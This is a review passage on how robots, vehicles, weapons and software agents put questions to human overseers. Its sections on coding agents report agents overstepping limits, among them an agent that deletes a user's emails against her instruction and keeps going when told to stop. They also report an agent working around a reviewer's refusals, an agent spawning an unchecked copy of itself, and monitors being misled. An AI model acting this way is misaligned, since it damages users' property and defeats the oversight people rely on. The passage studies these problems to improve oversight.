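*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, describes a newer robot that lets users choose between confirming each step and having it continue by itself. By default, the robot waits for the user before it brings food to the mouth and before it moves away. On the automatic setting, it approaches once it detects a face at the expected distance and leaves once it detects that the fork is empty. The user can pause it at any time. If such a robot counts down before it moves and the user can stop the countdown, the automatic setting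 gives the user a veto.

Five users and one of the researchers' collaborators, who also has a motor impairment, each ate a meal with the robot outside the laboratory. Median times per bite ranged from one minute to almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. All but one rated their mental workload below the questionnaire's usual average, even though many steps needed their input. They also mostly rated the robot above their caregivers for control and independence. However, the researchers had not shown the five users the automatic setting, so these ratings can't establish whether people prefer to confirm each step or let the robot continue.

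Some users controlled the robot by voice or with a joystick in the mouth, which they could not do while chewing or talking. If the robot asks for confirmation, they have to swallow before they can give it. A countdown could be worse, because they might be unable to object before it ends, and the robot would take that as agreement. This robot also has an emergency stop button within the user's reach, which reduces the danger.

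The collaborator then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. In some lighting, it detected his face so unreliably that he did not want it to approach by itself, because he feared it would come near his eyes. Instead, he found a way to position the arm so that he could bring the fork to his mouth himself with a single button press. He said that being able to eat without frustration was "weirdly empowering", even if it took three times as long. He is a co-author of the study and helped design the robot, so other users may be less patient.

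His preferences also changed with the situation. He enjoyed using the robot at dinner while watching television, but he could not work while eating with it because it took too much of his attention. One setting per person may therefore not be enough. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) treats a robot's speed, how close it comes and how often it notifies the user as personal preferences, and studies how to learn these preferences from users with paralysis without tiring them.

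### Health professionals and a triage machine

In van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, seven health professionals shared difficult decisions with a machine. In a simulated pandemic, they sent patients to intensive care, to a hospital ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited for a decision. After a round without help, they tried three arrangements in the same order, although one person missed the second because of a technical problem:

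- The machine gave advice and the professional decided.
- The machine left the morally difficult cases to the professional and decided the rest, but the professional could change who decided each case.
- The machine decided every case, using rules based partly on the professional's stated values.

In the third arrangement, the machine waited a fixed time before carrying out each decision, as it would with a veto, but the professionals had no way to object.

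Three of the seven preferred the advice, and two wanted a combination of the first two arrangements. All seven were uncomfortable when the machine decided everything. One said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." They valued being able to reassign cases, which they said made them feel more in control, but two left the machine's cases with it without reading the explanations. Most struggled to keep an overview when they shared the work, because the machine could fill a bed they needed for one of their own patients. Similarly, a robot that answers some queries alone can change its supervisor's options in the rest.

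The professionals generally felt in control when they received advice, yet many changed their decision if the machine disagreed. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the advice came from the answers of ten people without medical expertise. *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis that tested a similar way of giving advice, without explanations, found that participants did not compensate for a machine's bias.

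Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a follow-up study with 21 people from outside medicine. Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. However, decisions followed the triage guidelines most often when the person and the machine divided the patients, and next most often when the machine gave advice. They followed the guidelines least often, and about equally often, when the machine decided alone and when people worked without it. More patients also survived with advice or divided work than when the machine decided alone.

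Asking these participants how much control they had would therefore not have identified the better arrangements. This may be partly because the ratings measured control poorly. One question asked whether care was well distributed, and a participant could agree without having controlled anything. The ranking also depends on the machine, which followed simple rules here. A better machine might have done well alone.

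The participants' triage decisions also showed no relationship to their stated values. Before working with the machine, they had said whether age, sex, marital status or profession should affect who got a bed. The measurement of these values probably failed, because even the machine that used them made decisions with no clear relationship to them. Van den Bosch and colleagues also suspect their method of eliciting the values. Pressure may have made participants decide differently from how they said they would, but that would not explain the machine's decisions.

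In *Don't blame me* (2026), the number of actions a person overseeing a system could select significantly affected how responsible participants considered that person and the system. It also affected how accurately and quickly participants made decisions. A designer who shortens a robot's list of answers to save the supervisor time may therefore also change how responsible the supervisor feels for the choice.

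## Records from deployed robots, vehicles and weapons

The evidence from real use comes mostly from company statements, official inquiries and field trials, because people running taxi services and air defence batteries don't assign users to different query modes or deliberately give them wrong suggestions. It includes failures that would be hard to produce in a laboratory, such as hundreds of vehicles needing help on the same evening.

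### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's driverless taxis, which run in several American cities, can send a question to remote staff when a situation is ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where the question may be which lane the cones close. The remote agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, rewind it, and see a 3D picture of what the car has detected.

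A Waymo agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or suggest a path. The car treats all of this as advice. In a video Waymo published, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that agents cannot steer the cars. Some specially trained staff have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but at the time of the letter they had used it only in training.

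These requests fall into different query modes. The question about the cones is close to a supervisor decision, except that the agent supplies a fact and the car still chooses the action. A car that plans to cross a junction and asks whether it may is seeking confirmation. The car keeps looking for an answer while it waits. According to the letter, a reply takes seconds on average, and the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. In this it resembles the software agents in Wang and colleagues' model, which could withdraw a question.

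Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, far more than the dozen or so robots that one person could handle in the simulator experiments. But each agent answers the next request from a shared pool rather than supervising particular cars. This works as long as few cars need help at once.

When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a driving choice beyond its pre-approved behaviour, an agent can confirm it. If nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it defaults to a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote staff can become operators as a last resort, taking over a robotaxi and driving it at up to 10 miles per hour.

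### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but during the outage they sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

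Waymo (2026) reported in a timeline for the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxi service, that some traffic signals were dark by noon but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Cars that had sent requests waited for an answer, some of them at the junctions. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

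Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it.

In its summary of a city hearing on the outage, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since 829 cars made 1,593 stops. The SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's percentage well.

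According to the same summary, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the confirmation checks. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every long stop had happened at a dark signal, at most about 23 per cent of those crossings would have involved one. The true share is lower because some cars were stuck in ordinary traffic or behind other vehicles. The commission's definition also counts stops in which the car might have managed without help.

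There are other possible causes:

- Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. A car without a connection would get no answer however many agents were free.
- Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who helps one car at a time may free the wrong one first.
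- In Fortune (2025), the vehicle safety researcher Philip Koopman calls the event an "operational management failure" and doubts that the cars' software was at fault.

Koopman's explanation is compatible with Waymo's. The cars did what their designers intended, but the company kept them on the road for almost an hour after the requests began to pile up.

The outage also exposed a weakness in the usual reasoning about confirmation, which assumes that cars send questions about unrelated problems, so an agent is usually free and can reply in seconds. In a power cut, every car in the area sends the same question at once, and the queue grows just when a car stopped in a junction does the most harm. Some of that harm fell on people who had nothing to do with Waymo, such as whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

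Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can respond sooner. The company can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At these junctions, the software now makes many decisions that staff would otherwise have been asked to confirm.

This change resembles Petersen and von Stryk's rule for busy supervisors, but it is easier to justify because the cars had already crossed thousands of dark junctions. However, Waymo has not published how often agents answered "no" to these requests. If they almost never did, the checks prevented few mistakes and the change loses little, but if they refused, say, one crossing in 50, the cars will now have to recognise those cases without an agent's help.

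A two-minute time limit might also have helped, if cars that got no reply by then had pulled over beyond the junction. Zoox, another robotaxi company, says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer cars on the road if necessary, which prevents some of the queue.

The commission questioned Waymo in January 2026 as part of a wider revision of its rules, and Waymo replied that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for that proceeding. At the city's hearing on 2 March, the company apologised for the disruption. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey was asking the federal road safety agency to investigate remote assistance across the industry.

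*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that in November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways and barred them from those roads. The department was responding to more recent incidents, so the ban is not evidence about the confirmation checks.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A prompt reply can also cause trouble if it is wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent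 in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

The car had chosen the safe action by itself but gave it up because of the human's answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* treats this as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. However, a suggested path is much easier to reject than the answer to a factual question. A car can reject a path if its sensors show a cyclist there, but it asks a factual question only when it is unsure of the fact.

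It is still unknown why the agent got it wrong. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered old images. If the connection was working normally, delay seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Waymo gives a typical delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and the bus was standing still. The agent may have had a poor view or answered too quickly. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus while the Waymo car stood there, which might have led the agent to think the road was open.

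The wording may have mattered too. The question combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have meant that either was false. The question also left out that the car would drive on. An agent asked to approve "pass this stopped school bus" might have looked again.

Remote staff are only one source of such mistakes. Austin's school district had reported several cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software. Nobody can say whether asking agents made such mistakes more or less common without knowing how often agents correctly told a car to wait for a bus.

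### Tesla lane changes with and without confirmation

In late 2018 Tesla introduced Navigate on Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that proposes lane changes on motorways to overtake slower traffic or reach an exit. The driver had to confirm each one with the indicator stalk. In April 2019 Tesla let American drivers turn this requirement off. The car then announces a lane change and makes it unless the driver cancels within a few seconds, so the driver has a veto instead of a confirmation. The driver still has to hold the wheel and watch the road.

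Tesla said at the time that its cars had completed more than nine million lane changes suggested by the feature, and that drivers had covered over half a million miles with confirmation switched off. Neither number measures how many proposals drivers turned down or ignored under confirmation, or how many lane changes they cancelled afterwards.

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried the new setting in a Model 3 on motorways in Connecticut in May 2019. Its testers found that the car cut in front of others without leaving enough space and sometimes broke state law when overtaking. They often had to intervene and judged that the system drove much worse than a person.

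The test doesn't isolate the effect of the change of mode, because the same software would presumably have proposed many of the same lane changes if drivers had had to confirm them. But once confirmation wasn't required, a driver who had not seen a car coming up behind could no longer prevent a bad lane change by doing nothing.

Confirmation may create its own risk if drivers get used to flicking the stalk without checking the mirror. Comparing crash rates with and without confirmation could mislead, because drivers could choose the setting themselves. Those who switched confirmation off may have been more experienced, more trusting or more often on empty roads. Tesla has published no comparison that separates these effects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, later made driver confirmation of lane changes one of the safeguards it looks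 for in such systems. Some countries' rules on lane changes also require the driver's involvement.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

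In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings on the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and had received no reply to its electronic identification signal. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and they launched a missile. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

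A person therefore made the final decision, so the Tornado case is closer to confirmation than to veto. The automation had already detected the object, classified it and presented it as a threat, and the crew had to decide whether to believe the classification. They had little to check it against. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, which made it harder to find out what other units could see.

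The F/A-18 case was different. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how a false radar track looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers into their ready state, intending only to prepare them. But the battery was on its automatic setting, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On that setting, the crew's job is to stop any launch they disagree with, but they had almost no time to object because they did not know a launch was coming.

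The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It considered Patriot's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. The board called for better identification of friendly aircraft and information sharing between air defence units. It also called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The British inquiry also criticised the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles as too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

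More human control would probably not have been enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had control and chose to fire, and a confirmation step would protect the next aircraft only if the person confirming could see something that contradicted the system's label. Waiting longer might have saved the Tornado, but a real missile could have destroyed the radar and killed the Patriot crew in that time. Whoever sets the decision time has to weigh both errors. When friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, a setting meant for the opposite situation will mostly endanger friendly forces.

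### A guide robot in a train station

*Field Trial of a Networked Robot at a Train Station*, by Shiomi, Sakamoto and colleagues, describes a robot that gave directions to 38 nearby places. It approached visitors, greeted them and asked where they wanted to go. If it had difficulty, it called a remote operator, who listened in and selected its next behaviour from a menu. The operator stayed in charge until the conversation ended. This resembles a supervisor decision, but the robot handed over the rest of the conversation rather than a single choice.

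The robot called for help if it heard no answer twice, went through more than ten behaviours without giving directions, or offered directions three times or more. Phrases such as "That's not right" also triggered a call. Over six days, the researchers alternated between periods with and without an operator.

| | With operator | Without operator |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 91 | 77 |
| Visitors who got correct directions | 68.1% | 29.9% |

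The robot's main problem was speech recognition, which got over 90 per cent of words right in the laboratory but understood only 21 per cent of the sentences it picked up at the station. Much of the operator's contribution was understanding what people said, so the gap would probably be smaller with today's speech recognition.

Shiomi and colleagues counted 85 situations that needed an operator, in which a visitor either asked for directions twice or looked at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it had spoken. The robot called for help before the conversation ended in 72 of them (84.7 per cent), but made only 32 of those calls within ten seconds. In most of the failures that remained when an operator was available, the visitor left before the operator took over. People in a public place may wait only a few seconds for the robot to ask for help, so a call made after half a minute counts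 as a success in the statistics but does not help the visitor.

The robot rarely called the operator unnecessarily, doing so in 23 of 490 situations that didn't need one. As with computed answers, its most troublesome mistakes were the confident ones, when it misheard a destination and gave the wrong directions without calling the operator.

The operator controlled the robot for 25 per cent of the experiment but for 57 per cent of the time it spent in conversation, because the robot had nobody to talk to for more than half of the experiment. The 25 per cent figure therefore does not show that one person could run four such robots. Even if each robot needed the operator a quarter of the time, independently of the others, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one other robot needed help whenever one did. At a station, their needs would not be independent, because each arriving train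 brings visitors to all of them at once.

### Five robots and one operator

In *MOSAIC*, Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026) tested a team of five robots in a field experiment that imitated prospecting on the moon. Three fast scouts explored the terrain, and two slower robots carried instruments for analysing rocks and soil. Each robot picked its own next objective from a shared list, taking account of what the others planned to do.

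The system used confirmation and supervisor decisions at different points in the same job. When a scout detected a possible rock, it sent pictures and proposed the rock as a target, and a human decided whether it was interesting enough to measure. Later, an instrument robot drove up to the target and sent another image. A geologist chose the exact spot to measure, and the operator adjusted the position of the robot's arm. The robot suspended its mission while it waited for this answer so that it would not move on to another objective.

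Stopping makes more sense here than at a road junction. The robot is already in position, and leaving would mean driving back later. The other robots can carry on, so a slow answer delays one measurement rather than the whole team. If both instrument robots were waiting, all measurement would stop, and the scouts could only add rocks to the list.

The five-robot team completed 82.3 per cent of its assigned tasks, although one robot failed completely during the mission. Oberacker and colleagues report an autonomy ratio of 86 per cent and an operator workload of 78.2 per cent. They describe this workload as low, but it is above the 70 per cent limit from the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite, so one operator might not have been able to handle a sixth robot. If both figures are shares of time, they are roughly consistent, because five robots that each need a person 14 per cent of the time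 would take up 70 per cent of one person's time.

The "single operator" did not answer every query alone, because geologists at a second workstation reviewed the data and picked the measurement points. The experiment shows that one operator with expert help can run such a mission, but it did not test whether waiting for answers was the best way to do it, since no team worked without these queries or with a veto in their place.

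### What the records leave out

Of these cases, only the train station had a comparison group, and it compared having an operator with having none, not one query mode with another. For the other cases, we can only imagine the alternative. If Waymo's cars had crossed every dark junction without asking, fewer would have stood in the road, but one might have crashed. Companies could find out more at little expense. For example, Waymo could have a random half of its cars skip a low-risk question for a month, then compare delays and mistakes between the two groups.

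Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a meeting on 9 January at which Waymo's representative cited trade secrets and refused to say how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later the company released the figure voluntarily but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future. At the hearing in March it still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff help a car. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how rare mistakes like the school bus one are.

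Near misses are the largest gap in these records. The school bus had cameras on its stop arms to catch passing drivers, and the school district reported what they recorded. But if an agent wrongly tells a car that a lane is open and the car detects the cones in time, nobody outside the company is likely to hear of it. The opposite mistake, telling a car to wait when it could have gone, causes a short delay that looks like ordinary traffic. Waymo says it logs every interaction between an agent and a car and audits them regularly, so it probably has the data to calculate an error rate. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of the agents' answers against the video, including answers that led to no incident.

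## Software agents that ask permission

Software agents are AI models that write code, run commands or operate other programs for a person, and many ask permission before they act. A single session can produce hundreds of requests, far more than a rescue robot would send in a mission. Developers of these agents have published much more than the companies that run driverless cars, which won't say how often their remote staff help a car.

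### Permission settings as query modes

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Current agents offer several alternatives.

| Setting | What happens if the user is away | Closest query mode |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before each action | The agent waits | Confirmation |
| Ask once about a whole plan | The agent waits | Confirmation of many actions at once |
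| Rules set in advance | The agent follows an "allow" or "never" rule, but waits if the rule is "ask" | Fixed default, or confirmation for "ask" |
| Run freely until interrupted | The agent carries on | A loose form of veto |
| Review by another model | The agent carries on if the other model approves | Algorithmic choice |

Agents also ask open questions, such as which of two designs the user prefers. If the agent recommends neither, this is a supervisor decision.

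An agent that runs freely resembles a veto query with no execution delay and a veto window that stays open while the agent works. But the agent doesn't announce each action, so the user has to notice any problem, like the controllers in Dekker and Woods's study. None of these settings includes a timed veto. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests adding one for reversible actions, with a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

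Agents differ in how much they ask about at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of 15 commercial systems ask about one command or call at a time. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can change only certain files, and asks permission when it needs to act outside it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, from the makers of the code editor Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40 per cent less often than unsandboxed ones.

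Telling an agent in plain words to ask first does not reliably make it ask. Yan cites a researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her real emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Rules set in advance

Yan compared three of these settings. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group answered only the requests that a model passed on, which included all seven unrequested actions. A third group began by writing "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

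| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although only the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the first group. Yan's data can't explain that difference. All three groups felt about equally in control, as in the follow-up triage study.

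Professional users often write very broad rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules allowed anything run through Python or a similar language, which is almost the same as allowing everything. OpenAI found such rules among its own staff, one of whom had given Codex standing permission to start a second copy of itself with the checks switched off.

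### From approving to interrupting

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

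Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which amounts to replacing confirmation with a loose veto. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions arises because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop a bad step by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

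Many interruptions aren't objections. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help. The interruption rate is therefore a poor measure of how many wrong actions people catch.

Watching also becomes harder with several agents, because someone who relies on interrupting has to be looking at the right agent at the right moment. Cursor reports that 86.6 per cent of its most engaged users started a conversation with one agent while another was running, compared with 25.2 per cent of those between the median and the top tenth.

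Claude Code also stops on its own initiative. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in 11 per cent. In most of the others, it asked for information or access. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

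*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order, with users interrupting Claude Code in 4.5 per cent of turns and Claude Code asking for clarification in only about 3 per cent. The paper draws on logs of almost 18,000 sessions with several agents, which developers had agreed to share. The two studies cover different users and periods and may count questions differently, so it is unclear how often Claude Code typically asks. Neither study shows whether it asked at the right moments.

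Users in the shared logs corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Most objections therefore came after the agent had finished. Programmers can work this way because they can usually discard bad code before it does any harm.

### Letting another model decide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that hands most approvals to a second model. Claude Code can read files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can review those changes later. The second model decides whether to allow riskier actions, such as most commands and requests to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decision.

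The model makes a quick first check and then looks more carefully at anything it has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first check alone wrongly stopped 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 per cent, but increased the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent.

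In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The Boeing pilots made a similar mistake when they approved a runway change without noticing what else the computer would do.

When the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user, so confirmation serves as a backup to the algorithmic choice.

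OpenAI's version reviews only actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found another way in four of the refused cases and asked the user in the other three.

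Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewing model into approving some actions. An agent that hid its intentions might also make a harmful request look harmless. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested Claude Code's version in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Yan reports that this version missed some actions that exceeded the user's permission when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

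These settings have spread quickly. A post in *Deep dive on sandbox*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, announces a similar mode for Cursor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by 12 November, interactive sessions of Claude Code started in this mode on every plan. Approval rates collected from now on will mostly come from people who chose to keep approving by hand, who may be more careful than the average user in the earlier data.

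### Two readings of a 97 per cent approval rate

Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests according to Anthropic's earlier account, and 97 per cent according to its August 2026 account. People may have stopped reading the requests, or nearly all the requests may be harmless, so that approving them is correct.

The approval rate does not measure how well users catch harmful requests. If one request in 100 is harmful, users who catch every harmful request and refuse 2 per cent of the harmless ones approve about 97 per cent overall, as do users who miss every harmful request and refuse 3 per cent of the harmless ones. OpenAI's reviewing model examines every request it receives and still approves about 99 per cent of them.

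Better evidence of inattention comes from a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would not run. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers stopped six of the 116 it let through. If a robot's supervisor caught only 13.6 per cent of its mistakes, the expected loss with confirmation in the earlier calculation would be 12.6, compared with 10 for a robot acting alone.

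The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, so most testers missed the command even at the start. The drop may be partly due to who reached 50 requests, since people who approve without reading get through more.

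Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of single requests. This shows that people don't approve everything automatically, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one only to ask for a change.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 per cent said that they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent that they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent that they had become less careful over time. But 76.6 per cent said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That would be a sensible way to save attention, but the planted commands suggest that people may overestimate how well they do it.

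Some requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain anything, so the user can't tell from the request whether it is safe. All 290 reports describe agents mishandling files, so they can't show how often approval goes wrong.

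Both readings are probably partly right, because people who see mostly harmless requests have little reason to keep reading them. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need several kinds of data:

- A random sample of real requests, graded for harm by people who don't know how the user answered. This would give the share of harmful requests and show whether users refuse them more often than harmless ones.
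- Planted dangerous requests in people's own projects.
- The time each user takes to reply. Someone who approves a long command in half a second hasn't read it.
- Results for the same people early and late in a session, with the planted request at a random point. This would separate fatigue from differences between people.

Developers already have the logs they need for the first and third of these, although privacy rules may limit who can inspect them.

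### Differences from physical robots

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. Programmers can also restore earlier versions of their files, but a robot can't undo the collapse of a wall or the harm to a person it has run over. In the software logs, people often object after the agent has acted, which would be dangerous with many of a robot's actions.

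Waiting for an answer also does less harm in software than in rescue work. A coding agent that asks a question at midnight can usually wait until morning with no change to the files, while a trapped person may not survive that long.

Anthropic's way of sorting actions could still work for robots. A robot could take reversible actions freely, have another program check the uncertain ones, and ask a person about the rest. But whether an action is reversible depends on where the robot is. Driving one metre closer to a warm shape is easy to undo on a solid floor, but perhaps not on rubble, so the robot would have to assess the ground before deciding whether to ask.

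## What the law requires and who is held responsible

Most laws on human oversight require that a person be able to understand, override or stop a machine. They don't mention query modes, so the designer has to work out whether confirmation or veto is enough. After an accident, a court or inquiry may have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the person who approved the machine's answer or failed to object.

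### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) explains that the people overseeing a system must understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that they must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state".

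Article 14 does not generally require a machine to wait for approval. Supervisor decision and confirmation easily comply if the supervisor has enough information to judge. A veto can also comply, depending on its timers. If the veto window closes before the robot starts across the rubble, the robot would need a separate stop control. That control might even make autonomous answers acceptable, as long as somebody is watching.

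The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. A veto can't satisfy this rule, because failing to object doesn't count as confirming. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate.

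Adding a second supervisor to the earlier loss calculation barely changes the total expected loss, which falls from 7 to 6.9. If each supervisor independently catches 70 per cent of the robot's mistakes, together they catch 91 per cent, and the expected loss from mistakes falls from 3 to 0.9. But waiting for both replies raises the average wait from four minutes to six. A second check is more useful before an arrest, when a mistake does more harm and a short wait may do little harm. The real gain is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because two people who see the same blurred picture with the same label will often make the same mistake.

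None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A manufacturer that has sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which would probably include a city fire brigade, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

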